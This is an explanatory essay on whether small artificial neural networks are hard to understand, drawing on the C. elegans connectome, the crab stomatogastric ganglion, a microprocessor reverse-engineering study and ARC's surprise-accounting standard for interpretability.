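# What small nervous systems show about whether small neural networks are easy to understand

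## The worm, the crab and the argument about small networks

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. Crabs and lobsters have a cluster of about 30 neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion (STG), that drives the movements of the stomach, and physiologists have recorded from it for half a century. Nobody can yet fully explain how either works. Researchers also study artificial neural networks, the trained mathematical systems behind current AI, and some of these are as small as the STG or smaller. These small networks may be hard to understand too, but that depends on whether they share the features that made the animals' nervous systems hard to explain.

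### Neurons, biological and artificial

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. Many of these signals cross chemical synapses, contacts where one neuron releases a transmitter that either excites the next neuron (makes it more active) or inhibits it. Two neurons can also share a gap junction, or electrical synapse, which lets current flow directly between them depending on the voltages on either side. Neuromodulators, such as serotonin or the small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides, change how neurons and synapses behave for seconds to hours. They can diffuse to neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released them, which is called extrasynaptic signalling. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, with a count of the synapses between them.

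The artificial neuron goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts, described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off. Its modern descendant is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed, simple function. One common choice keeps the sum if it is positive and otherwise gives zero:

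max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … )

Here the x's are the inputs and the w's are the weights. With weights of 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give 2, while inputs of 3 and 7 give 0. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. A positive weight is loosely like an excitatory synapse, and a negative weight is loosely like an inhibitory one. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes artificial neural networks as long chains of such operations.

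A neural network's weights start as random numbers. A training program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The trained network can do the task, but it comes with no explanation of how. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that explanation from the weights and activations.

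In the simplest networks, numbers pass once from input to output. A recurrent network has feedback loops. It takes in a sequence one item at a time, and each neuron's new activation depends on the current item and on the activations from the previous step. Nervous systems also have many such loops. Today's language models use a different design, the transformer, which processes many positions in a text at once and computes how much each position should draw on the others.

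### The worm

Sydney Brenner, the South African biologist who made *C. elegans* a laboratory animal, wanted an animal whose nervous system he could map completely and whose genes he could alter. The worm appealed to him partly because of its size. The adult is only a millimetre long and about 40 micrometres across, so it fits in the window of an electron microscope, he explained in *The importance of finding the wiring diagram*, an interview recorded in 1994. He planned for his group to work out the wiring, make mutants, see how their wiring differed and relate the differences to genes.

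Brenner also thought that an explanation of behaviour should predict what an animal would do in a case nobody has tried. He complained that neurobiologists instead postulate a new internal mechanism, such as an oscillator or a switch, for each new thing an animal does, and that a collection of such mechanisms can't predict untried cases. His example was gluing the worm to the bottom of a satellite. He thought that with a complete wiring diagram, one could compute the worm's outputs from its inputs and put the model on the satellite in its place. The worm's wiring diagram has still not met this demanding standard.

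The mapping was slow manual work. In the 1970s Brenner and his colleagues at Cambridge fixed worms in agar and osmium, cut them into thin slices, photographed these and traced the connections by hand in coloured pencil, according to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*. John White and colleagues published the nearly complete map in 1986. It covered all 302 neurons of the hermaphrodite, the worm's self-fertilising sex, and several thousand synapses. Scientific American puts the number of synapses at 7,000 in one article and about 5,000 in a later one. White's team grouped the neurons by shape and connections into about 119 types. The map also let biologists sort every cell as a sensory neuron, a motor neuron (which controls muscle) or an interneuron (which links other neurons), with roughly a third in each class.

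Dmitri Chklovskii, a physicist turned neuroscientist, took up the worm because its wiring was supposedly finished, but he found that the "nearly complete" map still had a major gap, according to a podcast from The Transmitter (2025). The gap was among the neurons of the ventral cord, the nerve bundle along the worm's belly. Chklovskii and his collaborators combined White's data with new electron micrographs and published a revised map in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009). In 2012, after about three years of work by much the same methods, Scott Emmons and colleagues added the tail of the male. The tail holds most of the extra neurons that bring the male's total to 383 by Scientific American's count, or 385 according to *Modelling Neuronal Behaviour with Time Series Regression* (2021). Their map also included estimates of each connection's strength,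 which the 1986 original lacked.

The 1986 map by White's team was also a composite of five different animals, as a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk points out, so it may not match any single worm exactly. Later comparisons have found that wiring varies between individuals, even though every worm grows the same set of cells.

### The crab

In the 1960s and 1970s, physiologists put electrodes into the STG's neurons, learned to recognise each one from animal to animal, and filled the cells with dye to see their shapes. They inferred many of the connections by watching how activity in one neuron affected another. The STG's wiring diagram therefore included information about activity from the start, whereas White's team had almost none when they drew the worm's. The ganglion has about 27 neurons in the crab *Cancer borealis*, and the usual round figure for crustaceans is 30. The chemical synapses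 among these neurons are inhibitory, and gap junctions are common, often between neurons that also inhibit each other.

These few cells produce two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm has three phases and runs continuously, repeatedly narrowing and widening the part of the stomach that leads to the intestine. A group of pacemaker neurons, coupled by gap junctions, drives it. The gastric mill rhythm is intermittent and works a muscular pouch lined with teeth that grinds up food. It starts when sensory neurons activate neurons outside the ganglion whose fibres release neuromodulators in the STG. Both circuits are central pattern generators, which means they produce a rhythm without rhythmic input.

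The crab and the worm are useful for different things. The electrical activity of a crab's STG neuron sets when a stomach muscle contracts, so the activity is very nearly the behaviour, and a researcher can link connections to activity directly. In the worm, it is easier to link a neuron to something the whole animal does, such as backing away from a touch.

### The argument

The case for pessimism about small artificial networks runs like this:

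1. Biologists have completely mapped a nervous system of a few hundred neurons.
2. They still cannot properly explain the behaviour it produces.
3. The cause lies in networks as such, and not in missing measurements or in biology.
4. So a small artificial network will be hard to understand even for someone who has all its weights.

Premise 1 is close enough to true, allowing for the gaps and the five worms. Premise 2 is a matter of degree. In a public debate in 2012, the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon said that the worm's connectome "by itself has not explained anything". Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, told Scientific American that much of what biologists know about its rapid behaviours came through the connectome, which her laboratory used as a starting point for hypotheses. Both have a point, as Martin Chalfie's work in the 1980s shows. He used the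 wiring diagram to predict which interneurons are responsible for the worm's retreat from a touch on the head and its advance from a touch on the tail, then confirmed the prediction by killing those cells with a laser. The result is a good explanation of a reflex, but getting it took an experiment as well as the map.

Researchers have had much less success explaining the worm's behaviour beyond reflexes. According to the essay in Asterisk, they have been trying to simulate its nervous system for more than 25 years, and the problem was still open in 2025. David Dalrymple, one of those who tried, wrote in 2011 that he would be extremely surprised if it were still open in 2020. Models built on the wiring diagram have also poorly matched the signals measured in living worms, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. So premise 2 is true of the worm's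 behaviour as a whole, but not of some of its simplest parts.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3. If the worm is hard to understand because the map does not show which synapses excite and which inhibit, that difficulty does not carry over to an artificial network, where every weight comes with its sign. The same is true if the cause is neuromodulators, which can change what a circuit does without changing its wiring, because an ordinary trained network contains nothing like them. The only difficulties that carry over come from features the two share, namely many densely connected units whose effects on one another do not simply add up. The worm may well be hard for several reasons at once. Premise 3 would then be true of some of them and false of others, and the worm's overall record would not be enough to determine which.

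### Who makes the argument, and who replies

No one seems to have published all four steps together. Noam Chomsky came fairly close. In *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012), he said that even with the worm's wiring diagram, "you can't predict" what the animal will do. But he was criticizing the methods of neuroscience, and a better method could answer his complaint. He suggested that researchers might be looking in the wrong place, and should ask what a nervous system computes before asking how its cells do it. Brenner himself had soured on mapping by then. Katz reports that he called the newer projects to map whole brains a "form of insanity".

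In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against trying to explain AI models from their parts, but they never mention the worm. They compare large models to the weather and to human minds, which scientists study at a higher level than molecules or single neurons, and they doubt that anyone could reduce terabytes of weights to a paragraph. This reasoning gets stronger as models grow and hardly applies to a network whose weights fit on one page. They also criticize the field because much of its work has been on relatively small models and may not scale. A reader could accept all of this and still expect small networks to be easy to understand.

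Premise 3 taken alone has more support. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that explanation in machine learning inevitably meets the same problems as in neuroscience, because complex systems are hard to understand with the tools both fields use, such as silencing neurons to see what changes. Ramaswamy's *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (2019) gives the most rigorous version of the argument. He imagined an experimenter who knows an animal's connectome, can stimulate or silence any set of its neurons, and wants to answer questions such as which is the smallest set of neurons that can still produce a behaviour when all the others are silent. Ramaswamy proved that no general method can always answer such questions without a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. This worst-case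 result shows that some circuits are this hard, but not whether a worm's nervous system or a trained network is one of them.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) reasoned from artificial networks to brains. They observed that researchers can inspect every weight and activation of a network that recognises images or plays Go, yet nobody feels that they grasp how it works. Missing measurements therefore cannot be the whole problem. They attributed much of the difficulty to the task, since three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe but no one knows a compact set of rules for playing Go well. The forum post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) similarly argues that any system that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to interpret, whatever its design. If that is right, the difficulty comes mostly from what a network has had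 to learn, and a network with one narrow task ought to be fairly easy to understand.

The most direct reply to premise 3 is *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), in which Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, lists the ways his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron in a network on millions of inputs, without noise. He knows the wiring and the strength and sign of every connection. He can silence any neuron, and colleagues elsewhere can study the same network, whereas a neuroscientist's animal dies. Neuroscientists who work on the worm often describe their problem in similar terms. The essay in Asterisk attributes the failed simulations to missing data. Electron microscopy works only on dead, sliced tissue, and the electrode method that long gave the best measurements of living cells could handle only about three neurons at a time. Barrett,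 Morcos and Macke add in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that biological networks are substantially more complex than artificial ones.

Olah's list shows that artificial networks are easier to study than brains, but not that they are easy to study. The smallest networks are a useful check on that. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, includes a recurrent network with 16 hidden neurons (those between input and output) and 432 weights. The STG has about twice as many neurons, and the worm, with 302, has about 19 times as many. The network is about as densely connected as the worm, with 27 weights per hidden neuron against roughly 23 synapses per neuron, if we use the figure of 7,000 synapses for the worm. Each weight is also a single fixed number, while a synapse's effect depends on its chemistry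 and history.

Ramaswamy's barrier hardly matters for a network of 16 neurons, which form 65,536 different subsets. A computer could try silencing every one of them in an afternoon. The 30 neurons of an STG form about a billion subsets, which would take 34 years to test at one experiment a second, and the worm's neurons form about 10⁹¹, far too many to test. ARC's researchers have every weight, no biology to contend with and a task that a child could do, finding the second-largest of ten numbers, but they still do not fully understand the network. This is better evidence that small networks can be hard to understand than anything about the worm, though its strength depends on ARC's definition of full understanding, which is demanding.

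## What it means to understand a network

ARC's definition is one of several in use, and people who disagree about whether anyone understands the worm often have different standards in mind. Four of them matter here:

- Naming the parts: finding out which parts a behaviour needs.
- Simulation: building a model that reproduces the behaviour.
- Prediction: knowing how the system will respond to any intervention, including ones nobody has tried.
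- A short account: giving a description, shorter than the network itself, from which the behaviour follows.

We can understand a system in one of these senses and not in the next. Suppose a stairwell light has 20 switches, and flipping any of them turns the light on if it was off and off if it was on. An electrician who removes the switches one at a time finds that the light goes dead each time, because each removal breaks the circuit. She has identified the parts but can't yet reproduce the light's behaviour. A neighbour who has noticed that the light normally comes on at dusk and goes off at eleven can reproduce that pattern with a lamp and a timer, but the timer can't predict what happens when a child flips the third-floor switch. A table listing all 1,048,576 combinations of switch positions would predict the result of every flip, but nobody would learn much from reading it. The same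 predictions follow from a short rule, which is that the light is on whenever an odd number of switches are up.

Biologists and AI researchers have reached different points on this list. In Chalfie's work on the worm's touch reflex, researchers named the parts and correctly predicted what killing them would do, but biologists cannot simulate the worm's behaviour as a whole. Anyone who has a trained network's weights can run an exact copy of it, change any weight in the copy and run it again. She therefore has simulation and prediction from the start, but may lack the short account. "Nobody understands it" means something different in each case, and the failure to simulate the worm is not evidence that a small artificial network has no short account.

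Lillicrap and Kording treat compactness as necessary for understanding, at least so far. They suggest testing a description by whether a programmer could use it to write a working network without training one. In 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks that recognise photographs below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the compressed versions were unreadable.

However, the number of neurons is a poor guide to the length of the shortest account. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons in which six numbers are enough to describe the activity of every neuron at any moment. The neurons only add up their weighted inputs, and their connections follow a few shared patterns that confine the activity to six dimensions. A much smaller network without such patterns could need a longer description.

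### Selverston's doubts about rhythm circuits

In *Are central pattern generators understandable?*, Selverston (1980) judged that physiologists would probably never completely understand any but the simplest central pattern generators with the techniques they had then. Circuits like the crab's had by that time been studied for more than a decade. He thought the chief obstacle was that physiologists could not find and characterise all the interneurons that belong to a circuit. He also objected that their data were usually too limited to test a specific model, so they made up mechanisms to fit the case at hand, and these usually turned out to be wrong. Modelling had not helped much either, which he blamed more on the experimenters' incomplete data than on the models.

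Selverston proposed that physiologists identify and characterise every element of the circuit, specify the synapses between the elements, and then use this table of connections to analyse the nonlinear properties of the synapses and how they interact. An effect is nonlinear when it does not grow in proportion to its cause, so two inputs together may have more or less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

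The journal ran commentaries on the article, and Grillner (1980), in *Can mammalian pattern generators be understood?*, asked the same question about mammals, whose circuits have far more cells. Selverston later became more hopeful. In a 2010 review, he judged that biologists had described a reasonable number of invertebrate pattern generators well enough to explain mechanistically how they work, although this research had produced few general principles.

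For an artificial network, the first two of Selverston's steps require no work, and his main obstacle disappears. The third step remains, because artificial neurons are nonlinear too (they turn negative sums into zero), and someone still has to work out what many of them do in combination.

### A digital twin of the worm

*To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023) argues that biologists could now simulate the worm if they collected the right data. It attributes the failure of earlier attempts to a shortage of measurements that show cause and effect. Recordings of an undisturbed worm show which neurons are active together, but a model fitted to them can reproduce those correlations and still be wrong about what causes them.

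The plan is to stimulate neurons and record what all the others do. The experimenters would treat each neuron as a function that turns the activity of its inputs into an output, whether the inputs arrive through synapses or by diffusion. To measure these functions, they would breed worms in which about two randomly chosen neurons respond to light. They would then flash the light, film the activity of the whole nervous system and repeat this with many thousands of worms. The 302 neurons form about 90,000 ordered pairs, few enough to test the effect of stimulating every pair. The proposal's estimate is 900,000 seconds of recording, for instance ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. (The proposal gives this as 250 days, but it is 250 hours.) The estimate is very uncertain because nobody knows how complicated a worm neuron's function is. In a test on a simulated network of 100 simple neurons,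 adding artificial stimulation improved the predictions far more than recording for longer did.

Success would mean a "causally correct 'digital twin'" that reacts to any stimulation as the real worm does. Connected to a simulated body in a simulated world, it should crawl forwards and backwards, turn, stop, feed, lay eggs, defecate and perform the fixed movements of mating. Hundreds of twins should differ from one another about as much as hundreds of real worms do. Haspel and colleagues leave out learning because it takes longer than the recordings would last.

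All of this concerns simulation and prediction. The twin would put the worm's biologists roughly where AI researchers are when a network finishes training. It might also give them another network to interpret, since one of the proposal's suggestions is to train a transformer to imitate each neuron. Haspel and colleagues call prediction "only the first step" and hope that experiments on the twin would then let biologists explain its activity in terms such as memory and decision-making. Konrad Kording is one of the 28 authors, and his optimism here is consistent with his and Lillicrap's pessimism about trained networks, because expecting to be able to copy the worm does not commit him to a short account of it.

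### A microprocessor as the laboratory animal

It is hard to know whether a method can find a short account of a system unless we already know that account. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Kording therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely. Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) had already presented the idea as a thought experiment. In it, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out those with a faulty display and discovers that the video card is necessary for video.

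Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502 in place of an animal. This chip was the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of Atari's game console. Enthusiasts had removed its casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing. This wiring map was in effect a complete connectome. Because every transistor follows the same known rule, the map was also enough to build a simulator that can run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so each behaviour was ten seconds of the game starting up.

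Computer science students learn a short account of how the chip works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and then repeats the cycle. One instruction may tell it to add two numbers held in small stores called registers, and the next may tell it to save the result. The unit that does the arithmetic consists of adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether any of the usual analyses would lead an investigator towards this description.

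They began with ablation, jamming each transistor in the "on" position in turn and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the total number of transistors.) The transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which a given game either needs while starting up or does not, but an investigator who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some were specific to *Donkey Kong*. The list of necessary transistors is correct for these three games but would probably not apply to a fourth.

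Jonas and Kording next looked at tuning, meaning how a unit's activity varies with something in the outside world. Neuroscientists have long used tuning to decide what a neuron is for. Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor switched on as a nerve impulse and compared the rate of these impulses with the brightness of the pixel that the game had most recently drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they examined had a direct role in setting it. The tuning probably appeared because both the brightness and the transistors' activity changed as the game moved from one stage to another.

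The analysis of the wiring did somewhat better. In the region around three of the registers, an algorithm that sorts transistors by their connections found some that hold a value in step with the chip's clock, some that mostly invert a signal, and some that control the registers. These groups are real, but the algorithm classed them as types, like cell types, when the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Someone who knew the groups also couldn't tell from them that the machine fetches and carries out instructions.

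Other methods gave the same mixture of true but minor findings and misleading ones. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they saw rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. They also used a statistical test to find which regions influence each other. The test correctly detected the decoder's effect on the status bits, but it missed the influence of the accumulator (the main register for arithmetic) on the other registers during *Pitfall*. Finally, they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals. Some of these matched the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are important parts of the chip, but an investigator could not have learned why from the analysis.

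Jonas and Kording could already simulate the microprocessor they studied and predict its behavior, and a short explanation of how it works existed. The methods they tested still did not get from complete data to that explanation. This weakens the argument from the worm, because the standard tools can fail on a network for decades even if it has a simple explanation. The same caution applies to artificial networks, since researchers who study them also rely on ablation and tuning.

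### Objections, and tests on artificial networks

Methods that fail on a chip might still work on a brain, because the two differ in several ways. Some neurons have thousands of times more inputs than a transistor, and neurons vary continuously, whereas a transistor is either on or off. Evolution shaped brains, while a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. Brain areas may also be more specialised than parts of a chip, which would make tuning more informative. Jonas and Kording accept that one should be sceptical about generalising from the chip, but they see little reason to think the methods work better on brains, which are more complicated in nearly every respect.

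A better objection, I think many physiologists would say, concerns the behaviours.

Starting up a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so a broken transistor can stop it for many reasons. Jonas and Kording agree that they would have learned more from ablation if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition. They didn't write special programs for the chip, partly because no biologist can do the equivalent with an animal. They also expect that better theories would help, since an investigator who suspected that the chip contained adders could look for them. Their conclusion is about the approaches neuroscientists were taking at the time, so other approaches might still work.

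Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that trained networks are a fairer test of neuroscience's tools than a chip is. Their units add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, so they fit the assumptions behind most of the tools. Lindsay also sees an advantage in nobody knowing beforehand how a trained network works, because investigators who know the answer may steer the analysis towards it. Investigators also cannot explain away a puzzling result with neuromodulators or an unrecorded brain region.

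When the answer isn't known, an investigator has to check her explanation by experiment. Lindsay grades a tool's results on four levels: nothing interpretable, a vague intuition, an insight definite enough to suggest an experiment, and an insight that the experiment confirms. For example, an analysis of a network that classifies handwritten digits might appear to separate the digit from the noise in the image. If that explanation is right, deleting the "noise" part of the activity should make the network more accurate.

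By then, some tools had already done badly on artificial networks. Several studies that Lindsay reviews found that sharply tuned neurons matter much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists tended to assume, and that strong tuning can even go with worse performance. Another study compared recurrent networks by which inputs produced similar patterns of activity in each, but the results depended partly on features unrelated to how the networks did the task. Analysing how the networks' activity changes over time gave more consistent results. Because the tools differ in quality, the failure of one is weak evidence that a network can't be explained.

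### ARC's standard

Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is often "indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". ARC's standard avoids this problem by replacing the feeling with a number. For ARC, explaining a trained network means giving a mechanistic estimate, one deduced from the network's structure, of its loss (the error score that training reduces) or its accuracy. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random examples and counting how often it is right.

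An example adapted from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows the difference. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and a rough argument from its structure gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. Someone then tries a hundred inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, assuming those inputs are typical. The mechanistic estimate is only about 0.0001, the contribution of the hundred inputs checked, because nothing yet known about the structure connects them to the rest. If the output is always 1, the weights should contain a reason for it, and the mechanistic estimate rises to 1 only once someone finds that reason.

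Mechanistic estimates can be poor. For a network that picks one of ten options, "10 per cent accurate" is a mechanistic estimate that can be made without looking at the weights. ARC therefore has two ways to judge such estimates.

One measure of understanding is how accurately we can estimate a network's behavior with a given amount of computation. If a network is right 95 per cent of the time, testing it on 10,000 random examples will typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many examples. A good mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate, on average, for the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that this is always possible given a suitable explanation roughly no larger than the network, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Estimates that use the network's structure can sometimes be far better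 than sampling. If a failure requires three independent one-in-a-million events, multiplying their probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸, whereas sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see the failure once.

The other is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) sets out. It measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin that lands heads carries one bit. The total for an explanation has two parts:

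total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part counts the facts about the network that the explanation had to include, and the second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still looks given the explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. An AND gate gives TRUE if both its inputs are true, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has two halves, which take the same eight inputs and feed into one final gate. It looks random, yet it gives TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Three observations gradually explain why:

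| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves match | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss. An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so adding one bit to the explanation to say that the final gate is an OR removes more than half of the surprise. On its own, the pattern of NOT gates removes barely more surprise than the number of bits needed to describe it. Combined with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, however, it shows that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite outputs, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR always gives TRUE.

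ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of selection used to produce it. Choosing one option out of 2ᵏ takes k bits. ARC made the circuit by choosing one half at random and copying it in reversed form, so there was no further pattern to find, and no explanation could bring the total surprise below 23 bits. For a trained network, the selection is whatever training did to the weights, and it cannot exceed the number of bits needed to write the weights down. A plain list of cases passes this test if the network has merely memorised some facts and nothing shorter accounts for its answers.

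The number of bits depends on which alternatives are considered. Counting one bit for the final gate assumes that it could only have been an AND or an OR. If more kinds of gate were possible, the same observation would take more bits to state. For a trained network, it is much less obvious what the alternatives should be.

ARC's standard also differs from requiring a short account that a person could follow. It allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as unreadable, provided that an algorithm can use it to produce good estimates. An explanation could therefore meet the standard without helping anyone understand the network. Conversely, someone might know what most of a network's neurons do, and correctly predict what silencing them will change, but still be unable to deduce its accuracy as precisely as they could measure it by testing the network on a few thousand examples.

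## What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome amounts to a table of synapse counts, with an entry for each pair of neurons. The weights of an artificial network form a similar table, but they specify exactly what one neuron passes to another, which synapse counts do not.

A synapse count doesn't show whether the synapses excite or inhibit. Biologists can often guess this from the transmitter, but the effect also depends on the receiving cell's receptor. Acetylcholine, for example, often excites cells, but the worm's SAAD neurons release it onto sensory neurons called OLL, which have a receptor through which it inhibits them. When Randi, Sharma and colleagues stimulated a SAAD neuron in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), the activity of an OLL neuron fell. Other cases are harder to guess. The neuron AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner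 AIY with glutamate, yet it excites AIY because it also sends a neuropeptide.

The number of synapses is also only a rough guide to the strength of a connection. The much larger map of the fruit fly's brain has the same gap. As Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues point out in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, it shows the paths by which neurons can affect each other but not how strongly they do so in a living fly. A connectome also leaves out the speed of a signal, how long its effect lasts, and how a synapse changes with use. It omits extrasynaptic signalling entirely, because that signalling leaves no contact for a microscope to find.

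Anyone simulating a nervous system from its map has to fill these gaps with assumptions. Modellers commonly infer each connection's sign from the likely transmitter, scale its strength from the synapse count and choose a standard equation for the neurons. The review *Connectomes* calls the result "a twin of the wiring", which captures much less than a full copy of the living brain would.

### The touch circuit

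Martin Chalfie's laser experiments on the worm's touch reflex were the first big success for the wiring diagram. They also showed that synapse counts are a poor guide to which connections a behaviour needs.

In the tail, the sensory neurons PLM detect the touch. They make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neurons, but only one of those classes, the interneuron PVC, is essential for the response. PLM reaches PVC through two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. In the head, the sensory neurons ALM and AVM together make 58 synapses, but only two of these matter for backing away, both of them gap junctions onto the interneuron AVD.

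Nobody could have picked out these links by counting synapses. PLM makes about three synapses per target class on average, so the four onto PVC hardly stand out, and the two onto AVD are 3 per cent of all the synapses made by the head's touch neurons.

The remaining contacts may still adjust the worm's response to a light touch or serve some other behaviour, since Chalfie's group tested only whether the worm could respond at all. By 2013, biologists had found a role in at least one behaviour for more than 60 per cent of the worm's neuron types, but they still did not know what most of its connections did. In every worm circuit they had worked out, the number of synapses was a poor guide to importance. Most early guesses about how signals flow through the map had turned out to be wrong.

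### Stimulating one neuron at a time

An experimenter can find out whether a behaviour needs a particular neuron by killing that neuron and watching the worm. To find out how the neuron affects other neurons, the experimenter has to activate it and record them. Randi and colleagues did this across the worm's head. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when active, because their calcium level rises. They held each worm still under a microscope, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds with a flash lasting half a second or less, and filmed the others. They recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each, or at most 75 hours in total. The digital twin that Haspel and colleagues have planned would need about 250 hours.

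The recordings cover 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 ordered pairs of them, about two thirds of all possible pairs. Randi and colleagues called a pair functionally connected if the second neuron responded reliably when they stimulated the first. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, passed this test. The test was strict, so some of the other 94 per cent are connected too. Many pairs passed neither this test nor a separate one for reliably showing no response. About 11 per cent of the functional connections were inhibitory. The true share is probably higher, because inhibition is only visible in a neuron that is already active.

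A functional connection can run through other neurons. The shortest wired path between functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps, where one step is a direct synapse. The results partly matched the map. Neurons were more likely to be functionally connected if they had a direct synapse, and the likelihood fell as the wired path between them got longer. Matching left and right neurons, which often share gap junctions, were eight times as likely to be functionally connected as two neurons chosen at random. But many pairs with a direct synapse reliably showed no response.

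That mismatch is not conclusive, because a synapse count describes one direct link, while the measured response adds up the effects of every route through the network. To make a fairer comparison, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, using synapse counts as connection strengths, taking the signs from gene expression and making common assumptions about timing. Then they stimulated each simulated neuron in turn. Pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response did tend to respond more in the living worms. Over all the pairs, though, the predictions had an R² below zero, which means they were less accurate than predicting the average response for every pair.

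The guessed signs and strengths were an obvious possible cause of the poor agreement, so Randi and colleagues fitted the model's signs and strengths to their measurements, without adding any connections that were missing from the map. The agreement improved but was still poor, which suggests that the missing signs and strengths were only part of the problem.

They next looked for signals that travel outside the wiring. Neurons store neuropeptides, and transmitters such as serotonin, in small packets called dense-core vesicles. Worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* have trouble releasing these packets. In 18 such mutants, a smaller proportion of neuron pairs were functionally connected than in normal worms, and the responses matched the wiring better, though still poorly.

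The neuron RID is the clearest case. It has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron (URX, ADL and AWB) would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants, and all three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. The shortest wired paths from RID to these neurons take two or three steps and depend on single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes.

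Across the whole atlas, 53 pairs of neurons had a functional connection in normal worms and reliably lacked one in the mutants. Randi and colleagues take these as candidates for purely extrasynaptic communication, and think the true number is higher. Some of the signals arrived in under a second, about as fast as signals between neurons in general, so they were acting as an ordinary transmitter does. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) mapped the many possible routes and found that the average neuron has more peptide links than synaptic ones.

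Extrasynaptic signalling cannot account for the whole mismatch, because the wiring still predicted responses badly in worms that largely lacked this form of signalling. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from the simulation, whose assumptions about timing and the shape of each neuron's response could be wrong. The worms may also be a source of error, because the genes that make their neurons light-sensitive and visible also make them sluggish. When free to move, they crawl at about 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. The same stimulation could also produce a response in one trial and none in the next, and sometimes the response changed sign. A model of the wiring cannot predict variation that comes from something else, such as the worm's internal state or differences between individuals.

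### Wiring and undisturbed activity

The atlas came after two years of argument about whether the worm's wiring is related to its neural activity. *NeuroPAL* (2021), by Yemini, Lin and colleagues, introduced a strain of worm in which each neuron has a recognisable colour. For the first time, researchers could identify each neuron in a whole-brain recording and compare the recording with the connectome. They found no correlation. Yemini told The Transmitter that some biologists could not believe the result, while others saw it as a natural difference between hardware and software.

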